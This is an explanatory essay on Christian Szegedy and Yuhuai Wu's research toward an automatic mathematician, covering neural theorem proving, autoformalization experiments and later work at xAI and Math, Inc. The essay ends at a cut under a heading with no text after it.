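# Yuhuai Wu and Christian Szegedy's work towards an AI mathematician

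## What did Szegedy and the N2Formal team set out to build?

Christian Szegedy and Yuhuai (Tony) Wu are computer scientists who worked together at Google Research on getting machines to do mathematics. Szegedy worked on computer vision first. The page for his TWIML AI podcast interview, *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, lists some of his best-known earlier papers, on the Inception image-recognition network, batch normalization (a method for training deep networks faster) and adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that fool a network). At Google he led N2Formal, a team whose stated goal was an "automatic mathematician". Wu joined the team and led its best-known experiment, in which large language models translated ordinary mathematical prose into a form that a computer can check. Rute (2022), in a post on the Lean proof assistant's user forum,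 credited that work to N2Formal and researchers at Cambridge. Szegedy and Wu both co-founded the AI company xAI in 2023.

Szegedy wrote down the plan behind the experiment in 2019, before the language models used in it existed. The plan starts from a practical problem with how mathematicians write.

### Proof assistants and what they cost

Mathematical textbooks and research papers mix English with symbols, skip steps that a trained reader can fill in, and rely on definitions in other books. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) calls this informal mathematics. Formal mathematics is closer to computer code. The user of a proof assistant, such as HOL Light, Isabelle or Lean, states a theorem in an exact logical language and proves it in steps that the program checks. Formalization means rewriting informal mathematics in such a language, and autoformalization means having an AI system do it.

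Proofs in HOL Light, the proof assistant that N2Formal used, mostly work backwards from the theorem to be proved. The user enters the theorem as a goal and applies a "tactic", a small routine that either closes the goal or replaces it with subgoals. To prove that x + 0 = x for every natural number x, the user can apply induction. That leaves two subgoals, the case of zero and the step from each number to the next, and an arithmetic tactic closes both. Many tactics also need premises, which are theorems already in the library, and much of the work of writing a proof is choosing the right ones out of thousands.

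Proofs checked in HOL Light can be trusted because only a core of about 400 lines of code can create a theorem, according to *HOList* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019). Everything outside the core can be complicated or unreliable, because a bad step fails. This works well for a neural theorem prover, a network that proposes proof steps for a proof assistant to check, because it can guess wrongly thousands of times without proving anything false.

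Formalizing mathematics by hand takes a great deal of labour. The Kepler conjecture holds that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Formalizing its proof took over 20 person-years, and the team also had to formalize a good part of arithmetic, linear algebra and multivariate analysis along the way. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) still describe the cost of extending hand formalization across the mathematical literature as prohibitive, while praising what AI systems achieved in 2025.

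### Why the machine would have to read

In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, Szegedy (2019) expected that without much more automation, people would not formalize a significant part of mathematics in the coming decades. The text was a draft of Szegedy (2020), which appeared in the proceedings of a conference on computer mathematics. Szegedy traced the goal of checking ordinary proofs by computer back to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, in 1961, and credited Josef Urban and Cezary Kaliszyk with most of the pioneering attempts. His own claim was that learning to formalize was the most promising way for a machine to learn to reason, and that it could produce a human-level mathematician within about a decade.

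Szegedy admitted that he would have liked to do without translation, which adds to the already hard task of proving theorems. He allowed that a machine might still learn to reason entirely in formal language, but he saw very hard problems with this, starting with a lack of data. Nearly all of mathematics exists only as prose, so a purely formal system has few statements to train on or be tested on.

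DeepMind's AlphaZero had got round a similar shortage by learning go, chess and shogi entirely from games against itself. Unlike those games, mathematics has no opponent and no rule for who wins. A machine can derive true statements for ever, but almost all of them are worthless, and nobody has a definition of "interesting" that it could use to pick out the good ones. Szegedy pointed out that what mathematicians found interesting a century ago may look trivial today, and that it is hard to predict which area of mathematics will matter for another.

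Even a machine that somehow overcame this problem would develop its own system of definitions, and people would struggle to read its mathematics. In his conference slides, *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, Szegedy (2020) called such mathematics "alien" and asked how anyone would evaluate it. People would also have to formalize each new field by hand before applying the machine to it. He concluded that the safest option was to train on all of human mathematics, in the language people wrote it in.

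The argument from data is the stronger one. The worry about alien mathematics applies only to a system that chooses its own problems and invents its own concepts. It didn't apply to N2Formal's first provers, which worked through theorems people had already formalized.

Szegedy also expected a machine to learn translation and proof more easily together than separately. Written proofs have gaps, and a better prover can fill larger ones, so more of what the machine reads will pass the check. A better translator turns more prose into formal statements, which gives the prover more problems to learn from and better guidance for its search. Each skill would therefore produce training data for the other. This was the paper's central hypothesis, and in 2019 the evidence for it was indirect. It came from AlphaZero, fast progress in language processing, and systems that had learned to translate between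 human languages without matched texts.

### Translation by exploration

The obvious way to build such a machine is to join a translator to a prover. The translator turns a sentence into several candidate formal statements, and the prover tries to prove or refute each one until it finds one that is true but not trivially so. Proof is a useful training signal because a mistranslated theorem is often false and therefore can't be proved. The learner gets no such signal when a program written from an English description does the wrong thing.

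Szegedy nonetheless thought direct translation was brittle and unlikely to work. A paper may depend on an assumption made many pages earlier, or on a textbook's definition that differs slightly from the one in the formal library. Authors use the same word in slightly different senses. They also make mistakes, which human readers easily correct.

His alternative uses embeddings instead of writing out a translation. Embeddings are lists of numbers (vectors) that a network assigns to objects so that similar objects get similar vectors. The system would work as follows.

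1. A network *e* gives every formal statement *s* a vector *e(s)*. Training it on tasks such as judging which theorems help to prove which others should bring statements with related meanings close together.
2. A second network *a* looks at an image of a page *p* and predicts the vector of the statement's correct formalization. Nobody has that formalization yet. If we call it *t(p)*, the aim is that *a(p)* ≈ *e(t(p))*. Szegedy preferred images to text because formulas and diagrams carry so much of the meaning.
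3. A third network *g* guides a search. It starts from theorems that the system has already proved and applies rules of inference forwards, so everything it reaches is true. It earns reward for getting close to the vectors that *a* predicted.
4. When the search reaches a non-trivial theorem close enough to a target, the system treats that theorem as the probable translation of the page. It retrains *a* on the new pair, updates the other networks as well, and searches again.

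This approach is appealing because the translator can be imprecise. One sentence may have several correct formalizations, and since their vectors should cluster, *a* only has to land near them. Errors on some pages need not prevent progress on the others. The search can also easily generate its own practice examples by treating whatever it reaches as if that had been the target from the start, a technique from robotics called hindsight experience replay.

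In *Mathematical Reasoning in Latent Space*, Szegedy, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested one part of the design by asking whether a network could take reasoning steps on vectors alone. A typical step uses x² = x·x to rewrite 3² = 9 as 3·3 = 9. They trained networks to predict whether a rewrite would succeed and what vector the new formula would have, then fed the predicted vectors back in for further steps without showing the networks the formulas. The team later described the result as approximate mathematical reasoning, which is roughly what the design called for, though this experiment used no informal text.

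### How the loop could fail

Szegedy listed four ways autoformalization could go wrong. The initial translator might be too weak to get the loop started. It might produce so many false statements that the prover verifies almost nothing, and progress stops. It might master one field but fail to move on to the next because the two are too different. Or the filter on candidate translations might be too lax, so the system would train on its own mistranslations and produce more and more of them.

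The last of these is the most dangerous because a proof assistant cannot detect it. A proof assistant can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same thing as the original prose. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a mistranslation restricted it to numbers that are both even and odd, the statement would be true because there are no such numbers. The system could then prove it easily and appear to have settled a famous problem.

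Szegedy's draft suggests some ways to filter out bad translations. He proposed discarding a candidate if the prover can establish it without the results that the source paper refers to. Very long or repetitive statements are also suspect, and another network could translate each candidate back into prose for comparison with the original. Szegedy described these as "just a few heuristic indications" and called filtering one of the weakest points of the proposal. To start the loop, the first translator might have to match individual words, using a hand-made dictionary for fewer than a thousand formal definitions, with a few hundred labelled statements from the book on the Kepler proof as a test. Szegedy wrote that it was also "highly uncertain" how good the first matches had to be for the loop to sustain itself.

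The proposal was least certain where it dealt with human language, in getting a translator started and in knowing when its translations were right. By his July 2020 talk, Szegedy's list of ideas began with pretraining large models on all available mathematics, formal and informal. Wu's 2022 experiment went further and used the direct translation that the draft had warned against.

### What N2Formal had built by 2021

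The team began with formal proof, releasing HOList in 2019. HOList lets a machine-learning program operate the proof assistant HOL Light, and it supplies 29,462 theorems and lemmas for training and testing. These cover basic mathematics, a lot of calculus and complex analysis, and most of the Kepler proof. HOList's prover, DeepHOL, uses a neural network to turn the current goal into a vector and score 41 possible tactics. A second part of the network turns each available theorem into a vector and scores how useful it would be as a premise. DeepHOL then tries the best combinations in a simple breadth-first search.

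DeepHOL learned first by imitating human proofs and then from proofs it found itself. In each round it attempted 2,000 theorems from the training set, spread over 1,000 processor cores. It removed unnecessary premises from every proof it found, added the proof to its training data, and tried again with the retrained network. This is a form of expert iteration, in which a model searches for solutions and then learns from the ones that pass a check.

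In *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation*, Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues (2019) then trained the system without human proofs. Learning stalled almost at once, because an untrained network rarely picks useful premises from the roughly 10,000 candidates at a typical step, and without new proofs it has nothing to learn from. To address this, they added some premises that share distinctive symbols with the goal, much as a search engine matches documents to a query. Tactics can still work when given a few irrelevant premises, and pruning keeps the network from learning to select them. The table gives results for the same 3,225 theorems, which the team had kept out of training.

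| System | Human proofs in training? | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light's built-in first-order prover | No | 6.1% |
| DeepHOL, best imitation result | Yes | 32.65% |
| DeepHOL, imitation and practice | Yes | 38.9% |
| Later graph-based network, imitation | Yes | 49.95% |
| Graph-based network, practice without added premises | No | 7.0% |
| Graph-based network, practice with added premises | No | 56.3% |
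| Graph-based network, imitation and practice with added premises | Yes | 59.9% |

Practice without human proofs thus did better than imitation alone and came within four points of the two combined. A single run took more than 25 years of processor time. The system still depended on people, who had chosen and formalized the 10,214 theorems it practised on, and Szegedy noted in his draft that a large fraction of the statements had short proofs. His slides do include an example from topology, which he labelled "cherry picked", where the human proof runs to more than twenty lines and DeepHOL's is a single tactic with five premises.

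The natural next question was whether a network could supply the statements that a prover needs from people. In *Mathematical Reasoning via Self-supervised Skip-tree Training*, Rabe, Lee and colleagues (2020) adapted the training method of language models to formulas. A formula is structured as a tree, with expressions inside expressions. They removed one complete subexpression and trained a small network to restore it, usually with two other subexpressions hidden to make the task harder. About 360,000 statements from human proofs gave them nearly 26 million training examples.

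They tested the network on theorems it had not seen, counting a success if one of its eight best guesses matched the original exactly. It restored missing types (the labels that show whether a symbol stands for a number, a set or a function) about 96% of the time. It restored missing assumptions, such as the "x = y" needed for "a + x = a + y", 41% of the time, and missing sides of equations up to 47% of the time. Networks trained on arbitrary stretches of symbols instead of complete subexpressions restored under 4% of the assumptions and under 4% of the equation sides, and seldom produced a well-formed expression.

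A wrong guess can still be a true theorem, so Rabe and colleagues also treated the guesses as conjectures and tried to prove them with DeepHOL. With one version of the training, 26% of the completed statements in the assumptions task were both provable and new, as were 12% in the equations task and 13% of the theorems the model produced without a prompt. These are lower bounds, since DeepHOL could prove only about 58% of known theorems. With a second version, almost 98% of the unprompted theorems were provable but only 0.6% were new, because the model was mostly repeating its training data.

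To test whether the new statements were useful, the team added them to the library and counted how many were needed as premises in later proofs. That was true of 3,445 of the 3,857 statements from the assumptions task, and 49 of the 130 unprompted ones. The most used, with 1,728 uses, was that if b = a + c then a = b − c, a fact about vectors that people had proved many times in passing but never put in the library. A more original statement, that the terms of any sequence form a countable set, appeared nowhere in the human proofs. The team called this test a relatively low bar. A statement can pass it by filling a gap in the library, which is useful but far from a new idea.

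### The automatic mathematician

The team wanted to build an automatic mathematician, a system that could contribute to mathematical research as a colleague does, including by forming its own theories and conjectures. Markus Rabe, who worked on all these systems, and Szegedy set out this goal in *Towards the Automatic Mathematician* (2021). A prover that works only on statements people give it falls short of this goal, however strong it is.

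In Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, the mathematician Michael Harris passes on a challenge from his colleague Jean-Michel Kantor, who asks whether a computer can come up with the idea of the Poincaré conjecture. Kantor meant posing the question, which is about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, rather than finding the proof, which took about a century. Harris's own doubt draws on the geometer William Thurston, who said that people get interested in mathematics by talking to each other. Szegedy's plan partly answers that doubt, since a machine that learns from papers would at least learn whatever parts of those conversations reached print.

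Rabe and Szegedy doubted that setting two networks against each other, as in self-play, would be enough to replace the papers. In this setup, one network poses problems and the other solves them. The poser earns reward for problems at the edge of the solver's ability, so that both improve. Their concern was one-way functions, which are easy to compute and very hard to reverse. For instance, multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from the product is, as far as anyone knows, very slow on an ordinary computer. The poser could therefore earn reward by choosing primes, multiplying them and posing the product as a factoring problem. The answer would always be available, and adding digits would make the next problem harder, so the poser could keep earning reward without posing any question that a mathematician would care about.

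## What did Wu's autoformalization research add?

Wu earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto under Roger Grosse and Jimmy Ba, did postdoctoral research at Stanford with Percy Liang and Jay McClelland, and worked on Szegedy's team at Google. His goal was close to the team's. On his website, he writes that he chose mathematics as a starting point for studying reasoning, "with the aim of creating an automated mathematician".

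Wu and Szegedy were already writing together while Wu was at Toronto. In *LIME* (2021), Wu, Rabe and colleagues tested whether a network could learn habits of reasoning from text with no mathematical content. They generated random rules such as A\*A + B = C, random substitutions for the capital letters, and the resulting strings, then trained the network to produce any one of the three from the other two. Two hours of this training on a single graphics processor raised the network's later accuracy at filling in missing steps of Isabelle proofs from 20.4% to 26.9%. At guessing lemmas in Lean, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 29.8%. The network was a standard transformer, the design behind today's language models, whereas N2Formal's best prover in 2019 had used a network built specially for formulas.

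Wu also lists *Memorizing Transformers* (2022), which he wrote with Rabe, DeLesley Hutchins and Szegedy. It dealt with recalling texts longer than a language model can normally process at once. The paper that made the collaboration known came out in May that year.

### Translation by example

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, tested whether existing language models could translate competition problems into Isabelle with no training for the task. They used Google's PaLM and OpenAI's Codex, a model for writing code. The prompt showed a few problems, each with a formal version written by a person, followed by a new problem and the line "Translate the natural language version to an Isabelle version:", and the model continued the text. Since a proof assistant needs a claim rather than a question, the team added the answer to each question, as in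 "The final answer is 3", so the model had to translate the problem but not solve it.

One test was a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad. It asks for a proof that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Codex produced this:

```
theorem
  fixes f :: "nat ⇒ nat"
  assumes "∀ n. f (f n) = n + 1987"
  shows False
```

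The second line introduces f as a function from natural numbers (which in Isabelle include zero) to natural numbers. The third assumes that f has the forbidden property, and the last sets a contradiction as the goal. This correctly expresses that no such function exists, although the English version doesn't mention assuming the opposite. The proof, which Codex was not asked to produce, uses the fact that the equation implies f(n + 1987) = f(n) + 1987, so f pairs off the 1987 possible remainders on division by 1987. Since 1987 is odd, some remainder must pair with itself, which contradicts the equation.

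The result surprised the team because there is so little Isabelle code to learn from. The largest collection, the Archive of Formal Proofs, is 180 megabytes, at most 0.18% of Codex's training data, and almost none of it comes with a matching English version. The team searched the web for the model's translations and found no copies. Model size also mattered. The largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, correctly translated a word problem about schoolgirls lining up in rows, while the versions with 8 and 64 billion failed.

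The examples in the prompt also affected Codex's translations. Codex at first mistranslated a problem about a "linear function", but it correctly wrote the function as ax + b after the team added an example about a line through two points.

### How good the translations were

For a broader test, the team checked by hand Codex's translations of 150 random problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. They judged 38 (25.3%) to be perfect. The table combines their results for algebra, intermediate algebra and number theory. The rows total more than 150 because some translations had several faults.

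| Finding | Translations |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 38 |
| Concept not matched to its formal counterpart | 46 |
| Function applied wrongly | 35 |
| Missing or inconsistent assumption | 26 |
| Incomplete or unclear problem text | 26 |
| Syntax or type error | 20 |
| Concept missing from Isabelle | 15 |
| Other | 9 |

The largest group of failures came from ordinary words. One problem asks for the smallest four-digit number divisible by 47, which is 1034. Codex translated "four-digit" and "divisible by 47" correctly but left out "smallest", so its theorem states that every four-digit multiple of 47 equals 1034, which is false, so no prover could prove it.

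Another mistranslation is harder to catch. In the original problem, two three-digit palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards) multiply to 436,995, and the task is to find their sum, 1332. Codex dropped the condition that they are palindromes. But 585 × 747 is the only way to write 436,995 as a product of two three-digit numbers, so the altered theorem is still true. A prover could prove it without revealing the missing condition.

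People make such mistakes as well. The paper's list of perfect translations includes a problem about three friends on a map, for which Codex's theorem gives the sum of two distances as 5, when it is about 34. Another "perfect" translation assumes that a whole number equals 10¹⁰⁰/7, which is impossible. The figure of 38 may therefore be slightly too high. One of the human-written examples in the number theory prompt is also faulty, because it assumes that every integer lies between 0 and 121. Anything follows from a false assumption, so the theorem can be proved but is worthless.

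### Training a prover on the translations

The team then used the translations as practice problems for a neural theorem prover, Thor, which they trained by expert iteration. Thor combined a small language model with Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes a goal to outside automated provers. Rute pointed out on the Lean forum that Stanislas Polu and colleagues had already improved a prover by giving it problems formalized by hand. Translation could now supply such problems without the manual work.

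1. Codex translated 3,908 problems from the MATH training set. Isabelle accepted 3,363 of the results as syntactically valid.
2. Thor tried to prove all 3,363. It kept a queue of unfinished proofs, took the most probable one, sampled 32 possible next steps, and put those that worked back in the queue. It proved 782 theorems, or 23.3%.
3. The team retrained Thor on these proofs together with its original library of human ones.
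4. The retrained prover tried again and proved 1,011, or 30.1%. The team added the new proofs and retrained once more.

They measured progress on miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems that people had stated formally, half of them reserved for the final test. Thor proved 29.9% of the test problems before training, 34.0% after one round and 35.2% after two. Comparing Thor's own scores is fairer than using the abstract's figures of 29.6% to 35.2%, because 29.6% was the score of the previous best system, which worked in Lean.

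The number of problems solved rose from 73 to 83 and then to 86 out of 244. The first round clearly helped, but three more problems in the second are weak evidence that the loop would keep improving itself, and the team did not report a third round. The experiment also ran only half of Szegedy's proposed loop, because Thor learned from the translations but Codex stayed the same throughout and did not learn from the proofs.

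Keeping the translator fixed also avoided the runaway mistranslation that Szegedy had worried about, because the translator was not trained on its own mistakes. Mistranslations did get into the prover's training data, since the only filters were Isabelle's syntax check and whether Thor could find a proof. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,011 proved statements were faithful translations. This may matter little for a prover, which can still learn from a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

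### What became of Szegedy's design

Wu's team used Codex to translate text into Isabelle code, keeping little of Szegedy's original design, which relied on page images and vectors. Codex had already learned English, mathematical notation and some Isabelle from its training data, so the team did not have to solve the problem of getting a first translator started.

Szegedy had objected to direct translation because a sentence can depend on definitions given elsewhere. The 2022 experiment hardly tested this objection, since competition problems are self-contained and Isabelle's libraries already define most of what they mention. Szegedy still took up the new approach. His abstract for a talk at Rutgers University, *AI for Mathematics* (Szegedy, 2023), described language models and neural proof search as a promising path to autoformalization and human-level mathematical AI.

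The team also tried some university mathematics, with mixed results. Codex correctly stated a theorem about how many times a closed curve winds around a point. But it used the symbol for multiplying numbers when stating the theorem that any product of compact spaces is compact. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous function from a suitable set to itself leaves some point where it is. Codex omitted the condition that the function maps the set to itself, which made its version false.

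Translation in the other direction went better. Codex turned 29 of 38 formal statements into more or less correct English, though the team marked these more leniently. They suggested using such translations to create matched pairs for training.

The experiment covered only the statements of theorems. Translating a written proof also requires filling the gaps its author left. To formalize a whole theory, a model would have to keep track of every new definition, but the models of 2022 could process only a few thousand words at once. Wu and colleagues wrote that this step would need new research ideas.

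Rute had a similar view. He warned Lean users who thought autoformalization was near that it was "a really hard task", and saw progress on "certain classes of self-contained problems". He wrote that the result was "pleasantly surprising" for people working in AI, but not shocking. He also noted that the method didn't seem specific to Isabelle.

### From statements to proofs

Wu took up the translation of proofs within months, as one of two senior authors of *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022). Szegedy was not a co-author this time, but he commented on a draft. The method has three stages. A person or a language model writes an ordinary proof. Codex turns it into a formal sketch, which states the main steps but leaves out their justification. An automated prover then tries to fill each gap, using Sledgehammer and 11 common tactics.

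One of their examples is that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The written proof starts from the fact that a square is never negative, so 28(a − 5/28)² ≥ 0. Multiplying out gives 28a² − 10a + 25/28 ≥ 0, and since 25/28 is less than 1, the result follows. The sketch lists these inequalities in Isabelle, in the same order. None is hard to derive from the one before, so the prover has to solve several small problems instead of a larger one.

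The automated prover alone solved 20.9% of the miniF2F test problems. With sketches based on human proofs, it solved 39.3%, compared with 35.2% for the expert iteration a few months earlier. With sketches based on proofs by Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematical text, it solved 38.9%. When the team removed the written proofs and had Codex sketch directly from the problem, the score fell to 34.0%. It fell further, to 30.3%, when Codex had to write complete formal proofs without the automated prover.

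The written proofs did not have to be correct. Jiang and colleagues examined 50 Minerva proofs that had led to valid formal ones and found that 16 contained a clear error and 5 were nonsense that restated the conclusion. In 13 of these 21 cases the automated prover had managed more or less by itself, and in the other 8 Codex had corrected or skipped the faulty steps. Using flawed proofs was safe because people had already written the formal statements in miniF2F, so any proof that Isabelle accepted was a proof of the intended statement, except where miniF2F had stated it wrongly (the team found numerous errors in the benchmark). The experiment therefore tested the translation of proofs but not the faithful translation of statements.

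### Checking ordinary answers

Wu also worked on informal reasoning in parallel, again without Szegedy. He co-authored Minerva, which Wu says solved 51% of the MATH benchmark in June 2022, a score that a forecast had predicted for 2025. With Eric Zelikman and Noah Goodman, he co-wrote STaR (2022), in which a language model writes out its reasoning and is trained on the reasoning that reaches correct answers. This resembles expert iteration, but it checks the model's work against a known answer instead of using a proof assistant, so bad reasoning that reaches the right answer can also become training data.

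Minerva's score depended partly on sampling many solutions to each problem and choosing the most common answer. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but few to get it right, according to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). It fails when the same wrong answer comes up more often than the right one.

*Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024), the last joint paper from Wu and Szegedy's Google years, used autoformalization to choose better among Minerva's answers to math problems. Both were at xAI by the time it was published. The team sampled 64 Minerva solutions per problem, then had a language model translate the problem and each proposed answer into an Isabelle theorem, and each solution into a proof sketch. If Isabelle could complete the proof, the solution counted as verified, and the final answer was the most common one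 among the verified solutions. This method beat ordinary voting by more than 12% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

An unfaithful translation can make this check approve a wrong answer. If a problem asks for a positive x and the answer is 2, but the translation drops the word "positive", the check will approve x = ±2. Zhou and colleagues added two filters. The first replaces the theorem's conclusion with "False" and tries to prove the result. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other and could prove anything, so the system discards the theorem. The second filter, meant for other errors, asks the language model whether its translation was faithful. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that this could reject good translations and pass bad ones.

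### Faithful translation since 2022

Translations are now far more accurate. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They counted a translation as good if Lean accepted the code and a language-model judge found that it matched the original. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 83% at the first attempt, while the older GPT-5.2 scored 21%. A closer review of the newer models' 54 rejected translations found only 4 real errors, which suggests that their true accuracy is higher. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The 2022 test used different problems, a different proof assistant and different marking, so its 25% can't be compared directly with the 83%, but the newer test used harder mathematics.

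Smaller, specialized translators still score lower on harder material. In a human check by *MathForm* (2026), the best of four such models scored more than 30 percentage points lower on the harder of two problem sets.

Code that Lean accepts can still have the wrong meaning. Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.2 use tools and correct its code based on Lean's error messages. Lean then accepted 87% of its translations, but only 58% passed the check for correct meaning. One of the failures was the statement that a non-empty set of matrices closed under multiplication and inverses contains the identity matrix. The translation looks right but is false, because Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but lacks the identity.

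In *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, Min, He and colleagues (2026) report that no existing check is both logically reliable and broad enough for practical use. Comparison with human translations can also mislead, since a later review found mistakes in 118 of the 371 formal statements in one widely used benchmark. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines language-model judges with a test for empty theorems, much as Zhou and colleagues did, and adds a numerical test of whether a statement holds. These tests caught errors that every language-model judge had missed. The numerical test would also have caught the 2022 theorem about the three friends on the map, but it works only for statements that a computer can evaluate.

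## What happened to the programme at xAI and afterwards?

Elon Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023. Its twelve founders included Wu, Szegedy and Jimmy Ba, who had been one of Wu's doctoral supervisors. The company's stated goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. In its launch announcement, xAI (2023) listed autoformalization and the Memorizing Transformer among the techniques its team had introduced, and Wu and Szegedy had worked on both.

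At the launch talk that week, Szegedy spoke about the role of mathematics in understanding the universe. According to a transcript on Readwise, he said he had spent seven years trying to create an AI "as good in mathematics as any human". Semafor's *Elon Musk threw nine figure promises at top AI researchers* reported that several of the best-known recruits were excited about AI that could reason about the hardest problems in mathematics. Wu had earlier told The New York Times that he wanted to use machine learning to "solve mathematics".

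### Reasoning at xAI

Wu and Szegedy brought N2Formal's ambitions to xAI, but there is little sign that they brought its methods. No xAI paper or product on formal proof or autoformalization is publicly known. The 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues came out of Wu and Szegedy's time at Google.

Wu worked on the models behind Grok, xAI's chatbot. He was responsible for foundation models and reasoning and reported directly to Musk, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). At the presentation of Grok 4 in 2025, the speaker before Wu credited Grok's reasoning to reinforcement learning with a "verifiable outcome reward". In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts whose result passes an automatic check. The closest precedent in Wu's work is STaR, which also judged reasoning only by its final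 answer, whereas N2Formal's provers had every step checked. xAI used all 200,000 of its graphics processors for this stage of Grok 4's training. According to a transcript on Metacast, the speaker said this stage used ten times as much computing as any other model had received for it.

Szegedy left xAI in February 2025, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026). Wu announced his departure in a post on 10 February 2026. "It is an era with full possibilities," he wrote, in which "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains" (quoted in Business Chief, *Elon Musk's xAI*). Reuters' *Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026) noted that he gave neither his reasons nor his plans. Ba left within a day of Wu, and by then half of xAI's founders had gone.

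Musk immediately reorganized xAI around four areas: Grok's chat and voice product, coding, video, and a software company run by AI agents (Bloomberg, *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026). Mathematics was not one of them. In November 2026 three other xAI founders launched Epochal, a company that trains AI to predict events (Faisal, *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million*, 2026). Wu does not seem to have announced a new job.

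### Morph Labs, Math, Inc. and Gauss

Szegedy returned to formal mathematics, and by September 2025 he was chief scientist at Morph Labs, according to TWIML AI. Morph provides virtual machines for running AI agents and had also worked on models that write Lean code. Its founder, Jesse Han, is also chief executive of Math, Inc., a start-up that builds an autoformalization system called Gauss. AI Engineer's *Morph Labs* describes a partnership in which Morph supplied the computing environment for Gauss. It is unclear how much Szegedy himself contributed to Gauss.

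Gauss usually works from a "blueprint", a document in which mathematicians break a proof into small statements and record which depend on which. It translates the statements into Lean and tries to prove them. When it fails, it returns an analysis of what went wrong, which may be that the Lean version is a mistranslation, the step is too big, or the original statement is false. A mathematician then corrects the blueprint or adds intermediate steps, and Gauss tries again. Thousands of agents can work at once, each running its own copy of Lean.

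This is direct translation, which Szegedy called brittle in his 2019 draft. The blueprint makes it much less brittle, because people have already put the definitions in order and filled many of the gaps that authors leave. Lean users who discussed Gauss suspected that it ran existing language models rather than one specially trained for it. If so, it lacks the feature Szegedy cared about most, a translator and a prover that improve by training on each other's results.

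The table shows how quickly the formalizations grew. An earlier system, Trinity, produced the first, a proof that exceptions to the abc conjecture (a claim about whole numbers that satisfy a + b = c) are rare. Gauss produced the others. The figures come mainly from *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (Math, Inc., 2026) and *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026).

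| Result | Completed | Main human input | Lines of Lean | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions to the abc conjecture are rare | June 2025 | Not stated | 3,500 | Not stated |
| Strong prime number theorem | September 2025 | Blueprint, corrections, part of an earlier Lean project | 25,000 | About 3 weeks |
| Densest sphere packing in 8 dimensions | February 2026 | Blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean | 80,000, later cut to 60,000 | 5 days |
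| Densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions | February 2026 | The original paper | About 120,000 | 2 weeks |

The prime number theorem estimates how many primes lie below a given number, and the strong version limits the error in that estimate. On the project's page, Math, Inc. credits Gauss with most of the statements and proofs. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. described the division of labour on the Lean forum (Poiroux, 2025, *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*). People wrote the blueprint, although a language model supplied some of its informal proofs. Gauss wrote the four files that contain most of the new argument. For the rest, it repaired and adapted code from a public project led by the mathematicians Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao.

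The blueprint was very detailed. Adam Topaz, a mathematician who uses Lean, pointed out that an ordinary written proof would leave most of the blueprint's lemmas unstated. Poiroux agreed that it was dense, but said that Gauss could fill larger gaps as the work went on. Math, Inc. contrasted its three weeks with the 18 months that the Kontorovich–Tao project had taken. Jason Rute thought this was a poor comparison because many people had joined that project to learn Lean.

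### Packing spheres in eight dimensions

Sphere packing was a harder test and shows more clearly what Gauss added to human work. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest packing of equal spheres in eight dimensions puts their centres on a regular grid called the E8 lattice. She won a Fields Medal in 2022. Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began formalizing the proof with Viazovska in 2024 as a way to learn the mathematics from her.

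Viazovska's proof relies on an earlier theorem by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. Suppose that a well-behaved function *f* is never positive at a distance of 1 or more from the origin, and that its Fourier transform *f̂*, which describes *f* as a combination of waves, is never negative. Then no packing can fill a larger fraction of space than *f*(0)/*f̂*(0) times the volume of a ball of radius ½. Viazovska found a "magic" function for which this limit is exactly π⁴/384, the density of the E8 packing, so no packing can be denser. She built it from a function *a* that the Fourier transform leaves unchanged and a function *b* whose sign it reverses.

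Before Gauss finished the project, Hariharan's team had defined *a* and *b* in Lean but had not proved this property. Both functions are sums of integrals along paths in the complex plane. The proof involves moving those paths, which is difficult because they touch a line on which parts of the integrals are undefined. Gauss found a way to prove the property in Lean, helped by the team's earlier choices. For instance, the team had used rectangular paths because Lean's mathematical library already had the theorem they needed for rectangles.

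The 24-dimensional case depended less on people. Math, Inc. gave Gauss the published paper without a blueprint, and Gauss searched the literature itself when necessary. However, the paper follows the method Viazovska used in eight dimensions, and Gauss already had a complete formal proof of that case.

### The dispute with Lean users

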